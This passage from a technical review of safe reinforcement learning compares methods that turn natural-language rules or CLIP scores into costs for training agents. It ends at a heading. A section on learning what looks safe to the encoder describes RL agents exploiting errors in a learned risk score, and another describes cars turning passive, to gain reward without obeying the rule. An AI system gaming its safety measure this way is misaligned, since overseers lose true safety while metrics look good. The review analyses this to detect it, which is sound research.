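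Dong and colleagues show three examples in which the pattern is sensible. For "Lava is dangerous. Don't touch them more than eight times!", the predicted cost is near zero on the floor, higher on lava and highest at the eighth touch, when one more would break the rule. For a rule about health points, the predicted cost is higher on lava than on grass, in line with the points each takes away. For "After you touch lava, don't step on grass!", the cost rises when the agent touches lava. This last rule allows the agent to touch lava, so a cost for doing so may cause needless detours. Three selected examples are also weak evidence that the pattern is general.

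When an agent trains with TTCT, the cost at each step is

- 1 if sim_t is at or above a threshold β
- ĉ_t otherwise

The policy also needs a memory, since the current tile alone doesn't show whether the agent has already used up its three touches. Dong and colleagues give the policy a second copy of both encoders and fine-tune this copy during training. The copy that predicts costs stays frozen.

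### Violation rates with true and predicted costs

Dong and colleagues wrote more than 200 rules of four types. Three of the types correspond roughly to HazardWorld's. The fourth, which they call mathematical, describes a situation and leaves the agent to work out the consequence, as in the rules about health points.

TTCT was tested on Hazard-World-Grid and SafetyGoal with three constrained algorithms: PPO-Lagrangian, CPPO-PID and FOCOPS. CPPO-PID controls the Lagrange multiplier to reduce its oscillation. FOCOPS first solves for the best constrained update, then finds the nearest policy that the network can represent. An episode ends as soon as the agent breaks its rule, and the true cost is 1 at that step and 0 before it, so the average cost per episode is the share of episodes with a violation.

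| Task and algorithm | True cost | TTCT | TTCT without cost assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Grid, CPPO-PID | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| SafetyGoal, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| SafetyGoal, CPPO-PID | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| SafetyGoal, FOCOPS | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Agents trained with the full TTCT broke the rule less often than agents trained with true costs in all six comparisons. Their rewards were almost the same in five of them and higher in the sixth. For PPO-Lagrangian on the grid, for example, the violation rate was 28% instead of 61%, and the reward was 2.70 instead of 2.71.

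The paper's headline figure, a violation rate up to 4.0 times lower, comes from FOCOPS on SafetyGoal. The baseline in that comparison, FOCOPS with the true cost, was weak because it broke the rule more often than plain PPO, which did so in 32% of episodes. The safer FOCOPS agent also earned a reward of only 0.02, against 0.23 for plain PPO. On the grid, violation rates were 1.2 to 2.2 times lower, and the difference of 0.10 for FOCOPS is smaller than the spread of 0.20 between runs. More than a quarter of grid episodes still ended in a violation with every algorithm.

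Dong and colleagues then used the grid-trained TTCT, without retraining it, to supply costs in LavaWall, where the agent has to find the only gap in a wall of lava. The agent's violation rate was comparable to that of an agent trained with the true cost. The grid training had already included lava, so this tests transfer to a new layout more than transfer to an unfamiliar hazard.

### Accuracy at recognising violations

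The appendix tests how well the similarity alone recognises violations. In 98% of random pairs of one trajectory that breaks a rule and one that does not, the trajectory that breaks the rule gets the higher similarity. With the best threshold, 98% of the model's decisions are correct and it finds 98% of the violations, but about one flag in five is a false alarm (81% precision).

The four figures imply that only about 8% of the tested pairs were violations. A model that never flagged anything would be right about 92% of the time, so the accuracy is less impressive than it looks. The figures also imply that the model wrongly flagged about 2% of the harmless pairs. In training, the program checks the similarity at every step, so an episode has many chances to trigger a false alarm.

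The test has two other limitations. It pairs each trajectory with various rules, so most of the harmless pairs match a trajectory with a rule about something else. Recognizing those pairs as harmless is easier than telling the third lava touch from the fourth within the same trajectory, which the rules about counts require. Dong and colleagues also split the pairs at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing, so the same rule can appear in both parts. Yang and colleagues held out whole rules, which better tests whether a model can handle new wordings.

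Accuracy rises with longer trajectories, which contain more of the relevant history, and then falls slightly. Dong and colleagues attribute the decline to the transformer's difficulty in capturing information from the whole trajectory. Their main model uses trajectories of 200 steps.

### How a learned cost can beat the true one

In these experiments, an agent breaks a rule less often when it learns from TTCT's imperfect predictions than when it learns from the true cost. This is mostly because TTCT gives a cost at every step, while the true cost arrives only at the step that violates the rule.

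The following costs are invented, for an agent that touches lava four times under the rule that allows three touches:

| Touch | True cost | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.05 |
| Second | 0 | 0.10 |
| Third | 0 | 0.20 |
| Fourth | 1 | 1 |

The true cost is the same for an agent that stops after three touches of lava as for one that never goes near it. The learned cost totals 0.35 for the first agent and 0 for the second, which gives an agent a reason to avoid lava before it has used up its allowance.

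In principle, the true cost contains enough information. Tetteh and Fleming point out that a cost critic, the network that estimates future costs, can propagate the cost of an observed violation back to the states before it. This takes many episodes, particularly when the decisive step came long before the violation. The learned cost speeds up the process, but it can mislead the agent if it penalises the wrong steps.

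The ablation supports this explanation. Averaged over the six comparisons, the violation rate was 0.44 with the true cost, 0.24 with TTCT and 0.40 with TTCT but no cost assignment. Removing the early costs eliminated about four-fifths of TTCT's advantage. Individual results varied. Without cost assignment, two agents had higher violation rates than with the true cost, and FOCOPS on the grid had a lower rate than with the full method, although its reward fell from 1.52 to 0.79.

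The early costs also make the budget stricter. If v is the share of episodes with a violation and w is the average sum of early costs, an agent with budget d has to satisfy v + w ≤ d. If d is 0.3 and w is 0.1, the agent can commit violations in at most 20% of episodes, compared with 30% for an agent trained on the true cost. Lowering the budget for the true cost might therefore give some of the same advantage. Dong and colleagues compared 200 policies of each kind, and the best trade-offs between reward and violations came from policies trained with TTCT. This partly answers the objection, because a difference in budgets alone would not explain that result.

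A fairer baseline would be a hand-written cost that also gives early warnings, such as 0.1 for each lava touch before the limit. The experiments show that a dense learned cost can outperform a sparse true cost. They don't include a dense hand-written cost, so they don't show that learning the cost is better than writing it by hand.

### Where the labels come from

TTCT needs thousands of correct pairs of trajectories and rules, or at least enough to fill many batches of 194. To get them, Dong and colleagues collect trajectories by letting a random policy explore, then run a descriptor that uses templates to write down the rules each trajectory breaks.

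This descriptor does more than the one in Lou and colleagues' method, which only reports what happens at one step. To pair a trajectory with "do not cross lava more than five times", it has to count the lava crossings and compare the total with five. Somebody therefore has to program the logic of each rule type, as with POLCO's interpreter. The same program could supply the true cost during training. TTCT removes the need to run that program for every rule and environment after the model has been trained.

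The method saves work if users phrase rules in new ways or if the simulator's state is unavailable later. The random split of the pairs doesn't test new phrasings. The LavaWall results are some evidence that the method can be reused in a new environment, though only in a simulator.

Another weakness is that the cost model's training data comes from a random policy. Such a policy often enters lava but rarely carries out the long, purposeful sequences of actions that a trained agent routinely does. The frozen cost model may then have to score trajectories unlike any it learned from.

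### Learning from accepted and rejected trajectories

Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, replace the descriptor with a simpler kind of label. For each trajectory, or part of one, a person or a program states only whether the agent has stayed within acceptable limits. The method uses no rule text. Its model predicts a factor p_t between 0 and 1 for each step, and the probability that the agent has not yet broken the rule is the product of these factors:

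P(no violation by step T) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Training fits this product to the labels. The cost of a step is −ln p_t, so a harmless step with a factor of 0.99 costs 0.01 and a suspicious one with a factor of 0.5 costs 0.69. If the designer wants at least a share d of trajectories to be acceptable, the cost limit is −ln d, or about 0.105 for d = 0.9. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum of step costs, which PPO-Lagrangian requires. If the predicted probabilities are accurate, the resulting limit is stricter than necessary.

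This solves a problem with TTCT's cost assignment, because the sum of the costs now has to fit an actual label. A good fit still doesn't show which steps were responsible. Low and colleagues describe the step costs as useful signals for control, not as the hidden true costs.

TraCeS kept the average true cost below the limit of 25 in all eight tasks of its main comparison, without access to the cost function or the limit. PPO-Lagrangian, which used the true cost, exceeded the limit in three of the tasks but had a higher reward than TraCeS in seven. TraCeS needed between about 2,700 and 5,800 labelled trajectories per task, compared with 6,000 or 12,000 for a simpler method with the same information. Nearly all of these labels came from the simulator. In a small study with human labels, one person judged 100 trajectories per training run by whether a simulated runner had fallen, and TraCeS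 had fewer violations than two competing methods.

The model doesn't take a rule as input, so each new rule needs its own labels. It is also retrained as the agent changes, which avoids TTCT's dependence on a random policy but requires a person or program to keep supplying labels. The two methods could be combined by having people judge trajectories against written rules, which would remove the need for a descriptor.

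### Writing the memory down

For a short list of rules, it may be easier to state explicitly what the program has to remember. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. "No lava after grass" becomes

G(grass → G ¬lava)

where G means "at every step from now on" and ¬ means "not". A program translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that moves between a fixed number of states as events occur. This one needs three states: the agent has not touched grass, it has touched grass, and it has touched lava after grass. Entering the third state produces a cost, and the costs of several rules add up at each step. If the policy also receives the current state of the automaton, it has all the memory that the rule requires.

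Someone has to write the formula or check one that a language model wrote, but three states are easier to read than a 512-number embedding. The early warnings that help TTCT are also easy to add, for example as a small cost near lava once the agent has touched grass.

The automaton still needs a signal when the agent touches grass or lava. A similarity score could supply it, but an error would affect more steps than it does under a simple ban. Suppose the score falsely detects grass on 0.6% of steps, with errors independent between steps. In a 300-step episode without grass, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.994³⁰⁰, or about 84%. After the first error, the automaton treats all lava as forbidden until the episode ends. Rules about order therefore need much more reliable event detection than rules about a single step, and taking the events from the simulator is safer where possible.

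## Training the agent on the score

A risk score affects an agent's behaviour only if the training algorithm uses it. PPO-Lagrangian can use the score in three places: the cost of each step, the reward of each step and the update of the Lagrange multiplier. The policy can also take the rule's embedding directly as an input.

| Where it enters | What it preserves | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each step | When the danger occurred, and a budget | Nothing by design, but errors use up the budget |
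| Reward of each step | When the danger occurred | The budget, because reward can outweigh danger |
| Average in the multiplier update | The general level of danger | When and in which episode the danger occurred |
| Rule embedding as policy input | Which rule applies | Any reason to obey the rule |

Giving the policy the rule embedding does little on its own. In a task with two four-legged robots, Wang and colleagues found that agents given the embedding but no cost to learn from had an average true cost of 22.4, compared with 5.8 for agents that also trained on predicted costs.

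### Predicted costs in place of true costs

Lou and colleagues call their method PPO-CP, for "cost prediction". It is PPO-Lagrangian with the thresholded similarity in place of the true cost. Like the policy, the network that estimates future cost takes the rule embedding as an input, because whether a lava tile incurs a cost depends on the rule.

In the paper's formulas, the network that estimates future reward doesn't take the embedding as input. This is a small weakness because future reward also depends on the rule. An agent that has to walk around the lava will collect its objects later than one that can cross it. Without the embedding, the network can only learn an average over the rules.

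The clipping rule in the formulas also appears to contain a mistake. PPO compares a clipped and an unclipped estimate of the gain in reward and cautiously uses the smaller one. PPO-CP's formula also uses the smaller estimate for cost, where the larger would be the cautious choice. If the clipping limit is 20% and an update has already made a costly action 30% more likely, the smaller estimate is constant, so the cost term does nothing to make the action less likely again. Lou and colleagues kept the default settings of an existing PPO-Lagrangian program, so their code may not have this fault, but anyone working from the formulas should use the larger estimate for cost.

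The experiments cover the "random" and "longpath" layouts of a grid environment and the Easy, Medium and Hard levels of SafetyGoal. Each environment has its own 20 rules. Lou and colleagues trained each method four times per task. Plain PPO did not use the rules. PPO-Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) received the true costs and the same rule embedding as PPO-CP. CPO was run only in SafetyGoal because CPO's designers intended it for robot movement.

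PPO-CP learned safer behaviour than plain PPO and was about as safe as the methods that used true costs. In some tasks it broke the rules less often than they did. The paper presents these results as charts. Each method had four runs, so small differences between the constrained agents mean little.

On the random layout, PPO-CP and PPO-Lagrangian also earned more reward than plain PPO, even though they had an extra restriction. Lou and colleagues explain that an agent that finishes early has fewer chances to break the rule and also collects more of the shrinking rewards. But plain PPO also earns more by finishing early, so it had evidently not found the best policy for its own objective. The cost seems to have helped by adding pressure to finish.

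The comparison shows that predicted costs can replace true costs in small environments where a program describes each step correctly. It is the best evidence for this kind of training because the competing agents had access to the true costs, which PPO-CP was meant to work without.

### Why false alarms can make an agent safer

False alarms work like a smaller budget, and Lou and colleagues suggest that they explain why PPO-CP sometimes beat the agents with true costs. Their effect also depends on where they occur.

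In an invented example, an agent's shortest route runs beside lava for ten steps. The policy chooses its actions partly at random, so the agent slips onto the lava on 2% of those steps. The expected true cost is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 per episode. With a budget of 1, an agent trained on true costs can keep using this route. If the score also flags every step beside the lava, the route has a predicted cost of about 10. This is over budget, so the multiplier rises and the agent moves to a route further from the lava, where it no longer slips onto it.

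In this example, the agent with true costs takes a risk that its budget allows and earns more reward in return, so it has not failed. A fair comparison would also require training it with smaller budgets and checking which method earns more reward at the same rate of violations. Dong and colleagues made this kind of comparison for TTCT, but Lou and colleagues used one budget for each task.

The benefit also depends on false alarms occurring near real hazards. If the score flags ten steps on bare floor, the agent avoids that floor but is just as likely to slip onto the lava. Lou and colleagues do not report where their false alarms occurred, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

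### A separate cost for each agent in a team

Wang and colleagues extend predicted costs to teams with a method called SMALL, published at the AAAI conference in 2026. The agents share one reward, but each has its own cost:

ĉ = v × max(0, s)

Here v is 1 if a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, classifies this agent as breaking the rule, and 0 otherwise. The number s increases with the cosine similarity between the rule and a description of what this agent observes.

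Suppose the rule forbids entering a blue hazard zone. One robot is inside the zone and has a similarity of 0.7, so its cost is 0.7. A second robot is 3 metres away, but its description also mentions the zone, so its similarity is 0.65. The language model classifies this robot as not breaking the rule, so its cost is 0. With similarity alone, the two robots would have almost the same cost.

Each agent also has its own estimate of future cost, so training does not penalize the second robot for what the first one did. The program adds up the costs of all agents and compares the total with a single budget. The total is a sum of similarities, not a count of violations. If a typical violation adds 0.6, a budget of 3 allows about five violations. A designer who wants to allow three has to measure the typical value first or replace the similarity s with 1.

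SMALL fine-tunes its encoder on sets of three rules instead of pairs. The loss is

max(0, α + D(l₁, l₂) − D(l₁, l₃))

where D is a distance based on cosine similarity, l₁ and l₂ are similar rules, and l₃ is an unrelated one. The loss reaches zero as soon as the unrelated rule is further away than the similar one by at least α. Unlike the loss on pairs, it sets no target for the cosine itself, so it gives even less guidance on where a threshold should be. SMALL needs no threshold because the language model decides what counts as a violation.

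Wang and colleagues built SMALL on MAPPO and HAPPO, two versions of PPO for teams, and tested it in three environments: a grid, a two-dimensional plane with moving robots, and a motorway. On the motorway, five learning cars drive among five others under rules from the UK Highway Code. SMALL reduced rule violations in all three environments. Its reward was mostly similar to the original algorithms' reward, though 10–15% lower in some motorway tasks.

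The table shows results for two four-legged robots on the easy layout, averaged over three runs. The true violation counts were used only for evaluation.

| Version | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| HAPPO with the rule embedding but no cost | 12.5 ± 2.4 | 22.4 ± 4.0 |
| SMALL | 11.6 ± 2.1 | 5.8 ± 4.2 |
| SMALL with a random vector as the rule | 13.9 ± 2.7 | 34.5 ± 5.8 |
| SMALL without the flag v | 5.1 ± 1.5 | 4.8 ± 1.1 |
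| SMALL without the language model | 12.5 ± 2.5 | 10.8 ± 3.7 |
| SMALL without the descriptor | 7.9 ± 3.1 | 9.6 ± 4.0 |

SMALL's cost was 74% lower than HAPPO's, and its reward was 7% lower. Without the flag, the reward fell by more than half and the cost hardly changed. This would be expected if every description had some similarity to the rule, because even harmless steps would then have a cost. The version "without the language model" is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues say it relies on the encoder alone, which sounds like removing the flag, yet its results are very different. It may also leave out the step that condenses the rule.

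With a random vector in place of the rule, the agents' cost rose above HAPPO's. Wang and colleagues conclude that SMALL's gains come from understanding the rule. The test shows that the embedding's content matters, but it changes both the policy's input and the predicted cost. A random vector has a cosine similarity close to 0 with almost any sentence's embedding, so it probably removes most of the predicted cost. The agents would then have had little reason to avoid hazards, regardless of what they understood.

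The main comparison has a more serious limitation than Lou and colleagues' tests because none of SMALL's competitors trained on any cost. The results therefore show that training with predicted costs works much better than training without costs, but not how close it comes to training with true costs. Including a version of HAPPO with a multiplier and the simulator's violation counts would have shown this.

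### VLM-Safe-RL's bonus for safe-looking frames

Tetteh and Fleming's September paper takes a more cautious approach. Their method, VLM-Safe-RL, keeps the true cost and its budget. It adds CLIP's average danger score to the multiplier update and adds the bonus described earlier (0.1 × the confidence gate × the safe score) to the task reward. In MetaDrive, CLIP scores an overhead picture of the scene, which the policy never receives. If the picture shows something missing from the policy's observation, the policy can't learn to respond to it, and that part of the bonus is only noise.

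The researchers compared the catastrophe rates of VLM-Safe-RL and PPO-Lagrangian. An episode counts as a catastrophe if its true cost is more than 100, which is four times the budget. Each MetaDrive run had 50 test episodes, and each run in Bullet, the simulator with puddles, had 200. The last column gives 95% intervals for the difference between the two rates, which the researchers calculated by repeatedly resampling the training runs.

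| Environment | Runs per method | PPO-Lagrangian | VLM-Safe-RL | Interval for the difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Bullet | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

On Hard, nine of the ten runs had a lower catastrophe rate than the PPO-Lagrangian run with the same random seed. On Easy, all three runs had a higher rate, and Tetteh and Fleming have not identified the cause. Hard has denser traffic than Easy, but its maps are also larger, with seven blocks instead of three, so the experiment can't separate the effect of traffic density from that of map size.

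The size of the gain on Hard is uncertain. A second set of five runs with the same settings had a catastrophe rate of 27.6%, compared with 19.4% in the first set. Tetteh and Fleming meant the second set to test a calibrated gate, but the calibration was never applied, so the runs accidentally replicated the first set. On the four seeds used in both sets, the rates differed by 11.5 percentage points, almost as much as the 12.2-point gain over PPO-Lagrangian. The test scenarios also came from the same pool as the training scenarios, so the results do not show how the agents would drive on new roads.

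Changing the captions made little difference. On Hard, the catastrophe rate was 22.2% with the generic captions "the car is driving safely" and "the car is in an unsafe situation", and 20.4% with a more specific set. On Easy, both sets were again worse than PPO-Lagrangian. The details of the original captions therefore probably did not cause the gain.

In FormulaOne, whether VLM-Safe-RL looks safer than PPO-Lagrangian depends on which version of PPO-Lagrangian it is compared with. VLM-Safe-RL had a catastrophe rate of 8.0% on L2. A version of PPO-Lagrangian with the same number of update passes per batch had a rate of 2.5% over two runs, and a version with a quarter as many passes had 18.3% over three. Tetteh and Fleming draw no conclusion about safety from this track, because none of the policies they tested completed even one of its seven stages.

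### Less active agents

A car can avoid most collisions by hardly moving. On MetaDrive Hard, 28.6% of VLM-Safe-RL's test episodes had zero cost and a task return below 20, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian. Tetteh and Fleming take this as a sign that passive driving may explain part of the gain. These episodes were concentrated in two of the ten runs.

The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how large that part is. Each method had 500 test episodes on Hard.

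| | PPO-Lagrangian | VLM-Safe-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes | 158 | 97 |
| Passive episodes | 26 | 143 |
| Other episodes | 474 | 357 |
| Catastrophes among the other episodes | 33% | 27% |

Leaving out the passive episodes reduces the difference from 12 percentage points to about 6, so passivity could account for around half of the gain. This estimate is crude because it excludes episodes based on how they turned out, and some of them may have been careful driving in difficult traffic.

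The higher average return on Hard, −468 instead of −653, is inconclusive. Return and cost had a correlation of −0.995 across the runs, so return mostly reflects how much the car collides. A parked car has a return near 0, which raises the average considerably.

The bonus might encourage cars to stay put. On Hard, the gate is usually above 0.9 and the safe score is about 0.62, so an episode of 1,000 steps earns a bonus of roughly 55 wherever the car is. A steady bonus makes no difference if every episode has the same length, but if arriving at the destination ends the episode, a car that arrives early loses part of the bonus. Training with a constant bonus and no CLIP would test this conjecture. The next section describes a similar test, with a constant gate, from Tetteh and Fleming's October audit.

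There is a known way to add a bonus without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that this holds if the bonus for each step has the form

γ Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state, such as the safe score. Over an episode, each state's Φ is added once and subtracted once. If Φ counts as 0 at the end, the discounted bonuses add up to −Φ(first state), which the agent cannot influence. The agent still gets an immediate signal when a frame starts to look safer or more dangerous, but it earns nothing by lingering in front of a good view. VLM-Safe-RL's bonus does not have this form.

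### Why an average only shifts the budget

The multiplier normally rises when the average true cost per episode, C, is above the budget d. Tetteh and Fleming add a second term, so the update depends on

g = (C − d) + w (ū − τ)

where ū is the danger score averaged over each episode and then over the episodes in a batch of 20,000 steps. The weight w is 0.01 and the reference level τ is 0.5. While the multiplier is above zero, it stops changing only when g = 0, so it settles where

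C = d + w (τ − ū)

On FormulaOne L2, ū averaged 0.624, which changes a budget of 25 to 25 + 0.01 × (0.5 − 0.624) = 24.9988. All of CLIP's scoring during training therefore tightened the budget by about 0.0012 cost units, roughly a thousandth of the cost of one step of contact.

A larger weight would not solve the underlying problem. Suppose the average score is affine in the true cost, which means that ū = aC + b for some constants a and b. The condition g ≤ 0 then becomes

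C + w (aC + b − τ) ≤ d

and, as long as 1 + wa is positive, this is the same as

C ≤ (d + w (τ − b)) / (1 + wa)

The condition no longer contains the score. Its right-hand side is a fixed number, so the permitted policies are exactly those of ordinary PPO-Lagrangian with a different budget. Intuitively, such an average contains no information about a policy beyond its true cost. The false-alarm calculation in the section on turning similarity into a cost is a special case in which *a* is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate.

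The result requires the affine relation to hold for every policy the agent could learn, and Tetteh and Fleming did not test whether it does. If two policies had the same true cost but different average scores, the extra term would differ between them. With a weight of 0.01, though, even a difference of 0.05 between their average scores would change the limit by only 0.0005.

The weight would have to be about 8 to tighten the budget by one unit. The danger score's standard deviation from step to step was only 0.0065 on this track, so at that weight, a change of one standard deviation in the average score would move the limit by about 0.05. Nearly all of the effect would be a constant shift, which the designer could get more easily by setting the budget to 24.

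Averaging also discards the timing of the score. A score that rises for ten steps before every collision adds as much to ū as one that rises for ten random steps, so even a perfect warning would lose its value as a warning. Applying a penalty or bonus at each step preserves the timing.

The training program reduces the effect further. It updates the multiplier with Adam, an optimiser that divides each change by the typical size of recent changes, so the first update depends only on the sign of g. In two runs on MetaDrive Hard, the average cost was over budget by 45 and by 150, yet the multiplier moved from 0.001 to 0.036 in both. The score can therefore change the first update only by reversing the sign of g. In 8,572 batches from 189 runs, it never did so when the cost differed from the budget. Replaying the updates without the score changed the multiplier by at most 0.00036, so the improvement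 on MetaDrive Hard must have come through the reward.

### Learning what looks safe to the encoder

Training favors any behavior that increases reward without increasing predicted cost. The agent can do this by behaving safely or by finding situations where the score is wrong. The second often earns more reward because it doesn't require detours.

In the grid example from the first section, a shortcut over lava earns 5 and a detour earns 4. Suppose there are 50 such shortcuts and the score flags the lava on 49 of them. If an agent picks shortcuts at random, the score flags 98% of its violations. A trained agent learns to always take the one shortcut that isn't flagged, so the score flags none of its violations. Precision and recall measured before training can therefore be far too optimistic, even though the score itself has not changed.

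The consequences of such a mistake depend on how training uses the score. In PPO-CP and SMALL, real violations then have no cost. VLM-Safe-RL still applies the true cost to every collision, so an agent that exploits an error in CLIP's score gains a larger bonus but remains subject to the original cost budget. When true costs are available, it is safer to keep them as the constraint and use the score only as an addition.

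The number of scoring mistakes an agent can find also depends on the observations. A descriptor with a handful of templates gives the agent few sentences to choose from, and a person can check them all. Wang and colleagues' results with text are consistent with this. True violations fell by 74% after training on predicted costs, so their agents cannot have relied mainly on fooling the score. With images, every position and camera angle produces a new frame, and nobody can check them all in advance.

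For images, the evidence from these training studies is indirect. Huang and colleagues' driving agents hardly moved when trained on similarity alone, but their poorly scaled reward could explain this even if the encoder was accurate.

In the version of VLM-Safe-RL without the gate, agents on FormulaOne L2 recorded a return of 63.8 per episode, of which 63.5 was the bonus. Tetteh and Fleming therefore compare agents by task return alone. The high bonus does not prove that the agents exploited CLIP, because a score that hardly varies gives every agent nearly the same bonus.

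The incentive to exploit it is still considerable. If the safe score varies as much as the danger score, an agent that keeps it one standard deviation higher for a whole episode gains 0.1 × 0.0065 × 1,000 = 0.65, while these agents earned only about 0.3 from the task itself. The gate makes the incentive far stronger because its value can range from 0 to 1. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 throughout an episode adds about 25.

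The five runs with a calibrated gate are weak evidence that agents responded to this incentive. Their return averaged 31.8 late in training, and their task return in later tests was 0.06. A fully open gate would give a return of about 63.5, so the gate must have averaged about 0.5. The calibration sets the gate to 0 at a random policy's median margin. If that policy's margins follow a bell curve, its gate values should average about 0.3. Four of the five trained agents were above this level, and one reached about 0.8.

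The trained agents more often saw frames with unusual margins, which the bonus rewards. They may have sought out these frames, or the frames may have changed only because the agents drove differently from a random policy. Applying the same gate to frames from an agent that never received the bonus would help distinguish these explanations.

If the agents did seek these frames out, they could end up driving unsafely, because the calibrated gate also rises when the margin is unusually low. In recordings from the L1 track, every frame with a collision had a margin below the median. An agent could therefore earn a larger bonus while touching a barrier than while driving normally, and only the true cost would discourage the contact.

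In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how performance degrades when training optimises an imperfect substitute for the real goal. Tetteh and Fleming mention this work in their October audit, but they are concerned with a more basic problem. They argue that without knowing what the score responds to, nobody can predict which situations an agent will find to exploit.

A practical check is to measure the score's errors again on the trained agent's episodes. A person can label a few hundred steps, including many with a low predicted cost, since the violations the score misses will be among the low-cost steps. If the predicted cost has fallen during training but the labelled violations have not, the agent has learned to exploit the encoder's errors instead of following the rule. Scoring the same frames with another version of CLIP is a weaker check, because the versions tend to make similar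 mistakes.

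## Testing whether the score detects the hazard

A safer agent is weak evidence that its risk score detects danger. A bonus computed from the score can change how a car drives, for example by making it less active, even if the score is unrelated to the hazard. In their June paper, Tetteh and Fleming replaced CLIP's danger score with a measure of how unfamiliar the car's state was. The resulting agents did worse, so they concluded that CLIP's recognition of impending danger had helped. In September, they pointed out that the replacement had also removed the reward bonus and the confidence gate, so the comparison could not show which change made the agents do worse.

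The June paper's direct evidence was a plot of one episode in which the danger score rose several time steps before a collision. One episode doesn't show how often the score rises when no collision follows. The team's October audit therefore tests the score separately from any agent trained on it. Unless stated otherwise, the tests below use FormulaOne frames from the driver's viewpoint and the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP.

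### Record agents that never see the score

An agent that trains on a score changes its route in response, so it might avoid the frames needed to test the score. For the audit, Tetteh and Fleming therefore recorded agents trained without CLIP and scored the frames afterwards.

They then looked for contact onsets, defined as steps with a true cost after at least 20 steps without one. For each onset, they compared the score 15, 10 and 5 steps earlier with the score at a placebo point, a contact-free moment in the same episode. Because scores can be higher throughout one episode than another, they compared only within episodes, and most of the results below are in standard deviations of the score within an episode.

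Across three policies, 180 episodes and 130 onsets, the confidence gate fell about 20 steps (0.8 seconds) before contact, which looks like a working warning. The average fall was 0.16 on the gate's scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.8 standard deviations. On these frames, a lower gate value nearly always means a lower margin, so the frames became less similar to the safe captions relative to the danger captions.

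The gate's fall before contact could simply reflect the distance to the nearest barrier. The gate averages 0.72 in the closest tenth of distances, about 0.79 at medium distances and 0.65 in the farthest tenth. Because it rises and then falls with distance, a straight-line correction doesn't work. The researchers sorted the steps into cells with similar hazard geometry, such as distance, direction and time to contact, and compared each pre-contact step only with contact-free steps in the same cell. Across five definitions of the cells, the fall was between 0.131 and 0.153, and at least 98% of the pre-contact steps had a match.

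So the gate carries information about upcoming contact, and the position of the nearest hazard explains little of it. The fall also stays about the same size for the whole 20 steps, whereas a hazard detector would normally respond more strongly as a barrier fills more of the frame.

The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. When the test used ten policies instead of three, the average deviation shrank from −0.80 to −0.45 standard deviations (95% interval −0.71 to −0.20). Errors of this size are likely in any audit that uses only a few policies. The ten policies come from three training algorithms, and the two trained with Constrained Policy Optimization show no clear fall.

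### Check for a rise before contact

The September paper by Tetteh and Fleming uses a different test of advance warning. A contact-free step counts as positive if a contact follows within the next K steps, for six values of K from 1 to 40. The result is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive step scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The AUC is 0.5 at chance and higher if the score rises before contact.

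The researchers tested the gate, the danger score, the safe score and the margin on 180 episodes from each of two sets of policies. All 96 AUCs were between 0.149 and 0.497, below the chance level of 0.5. The step number alone did better, with AUCs of 0.512 to 0.614, because contacts tend to come later in an episode.

The two papers' results are consistent, although one reports a signal before contact and the other reports none. The September test checked whether scores rise before contact, and an AUC below 0.5 means that they are lower then. The audit measured that fall, and it could detect a small average shift because it combined many onsets, even though the scores of individual frames overlap heavily.

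One could try reversing the score so that its fall serves as a warning. At horizons of 20 and 40 steps, the reversed gate had an AUC of at most 0.581 after standardisation within episodes, below the minimum of 0.60 that the researchers had set in advance. The audit's deviation of −0.45 corresponds to a similar reversed AUC, about 0.62, if scores before contact and at other times follow bell curves of equal width.

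A test can also produce a high AUC without measuring advance warning. In June, Tetteh and Fleming reported AUCs of 0.82 and 0.78 for the calibrated gate on the two harder tracks, and called this a held-out test of whether the gate predicts danger. The September paper explains that they had calibrated and tested the gate on the same frames. The positive frames also showed contacts already under way, and the calibrated gate is high for such frames because their margins are unusual. On the L1 track, a threshold that caught 82 of the 83 contact frames had a precision below 2%, so it flagged more than 4,000 of the 25,000 frames.

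### Compare distant hazards with near ones

If the score detects hazards, it should respond most when one is close or straight ahead, but Tetteh and Fleming's audit showed the opposite. The deviation was −1.37 standard deviations (95% interval −1.79 to −0.96) when the nearest hazard was in the farthest third of distances, and −0.34 (−1.07 to +0.33) when it was in the nearest third. The deviation was also larger when no hazard lay within 45 degrees of straight ahead (−1.80, against −0.79 when one did), but that estimate comes from only eight episodes.

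The researchers attribute this to the captions, which describe a racecar on a track. A car that has drifted off course no longer faces the track, so its view becomes less similar to the captions. The car is also more likely to hit something soon. The score can therefore fall before a contact without responding to the barrier.

The researchers did not test the difference between the estimates for near and far hazards, so it is not firmly established. The published intervals suggest a difference of about 2.5 standard errors if the two estimates are independent, but they may not be, because the same episodes can contribute to both. The estimate for near hazards also depends on the choice of placebo points. When the program redrew these points 200 times, the estimate's interval excluded zero in only 10% of the draws.

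The result also depends on which objects count as hazards. In FormulaOne, touching the track's walls has a cost, just as touching a barrier does. If the recorded distance covers only barriers, a car about to hit a wall would count as far from any hazard even with the wall filling its view. In the September paper, Tetteh and Fleming report that FormulaOne policies covered on average about 2 to 6 distance units in 1,000 steps, so a car at average speed moves less than 0.1 units in 15 steps. The "far" group starts at 0.93. If the units are the same, a car at average speed couldn't cover that distance in 15 steps, so some cars in this group may have hit an object that the recorded distance doesn't cover. Recording which object each car touches would show whether this happened.

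### Swap the captions

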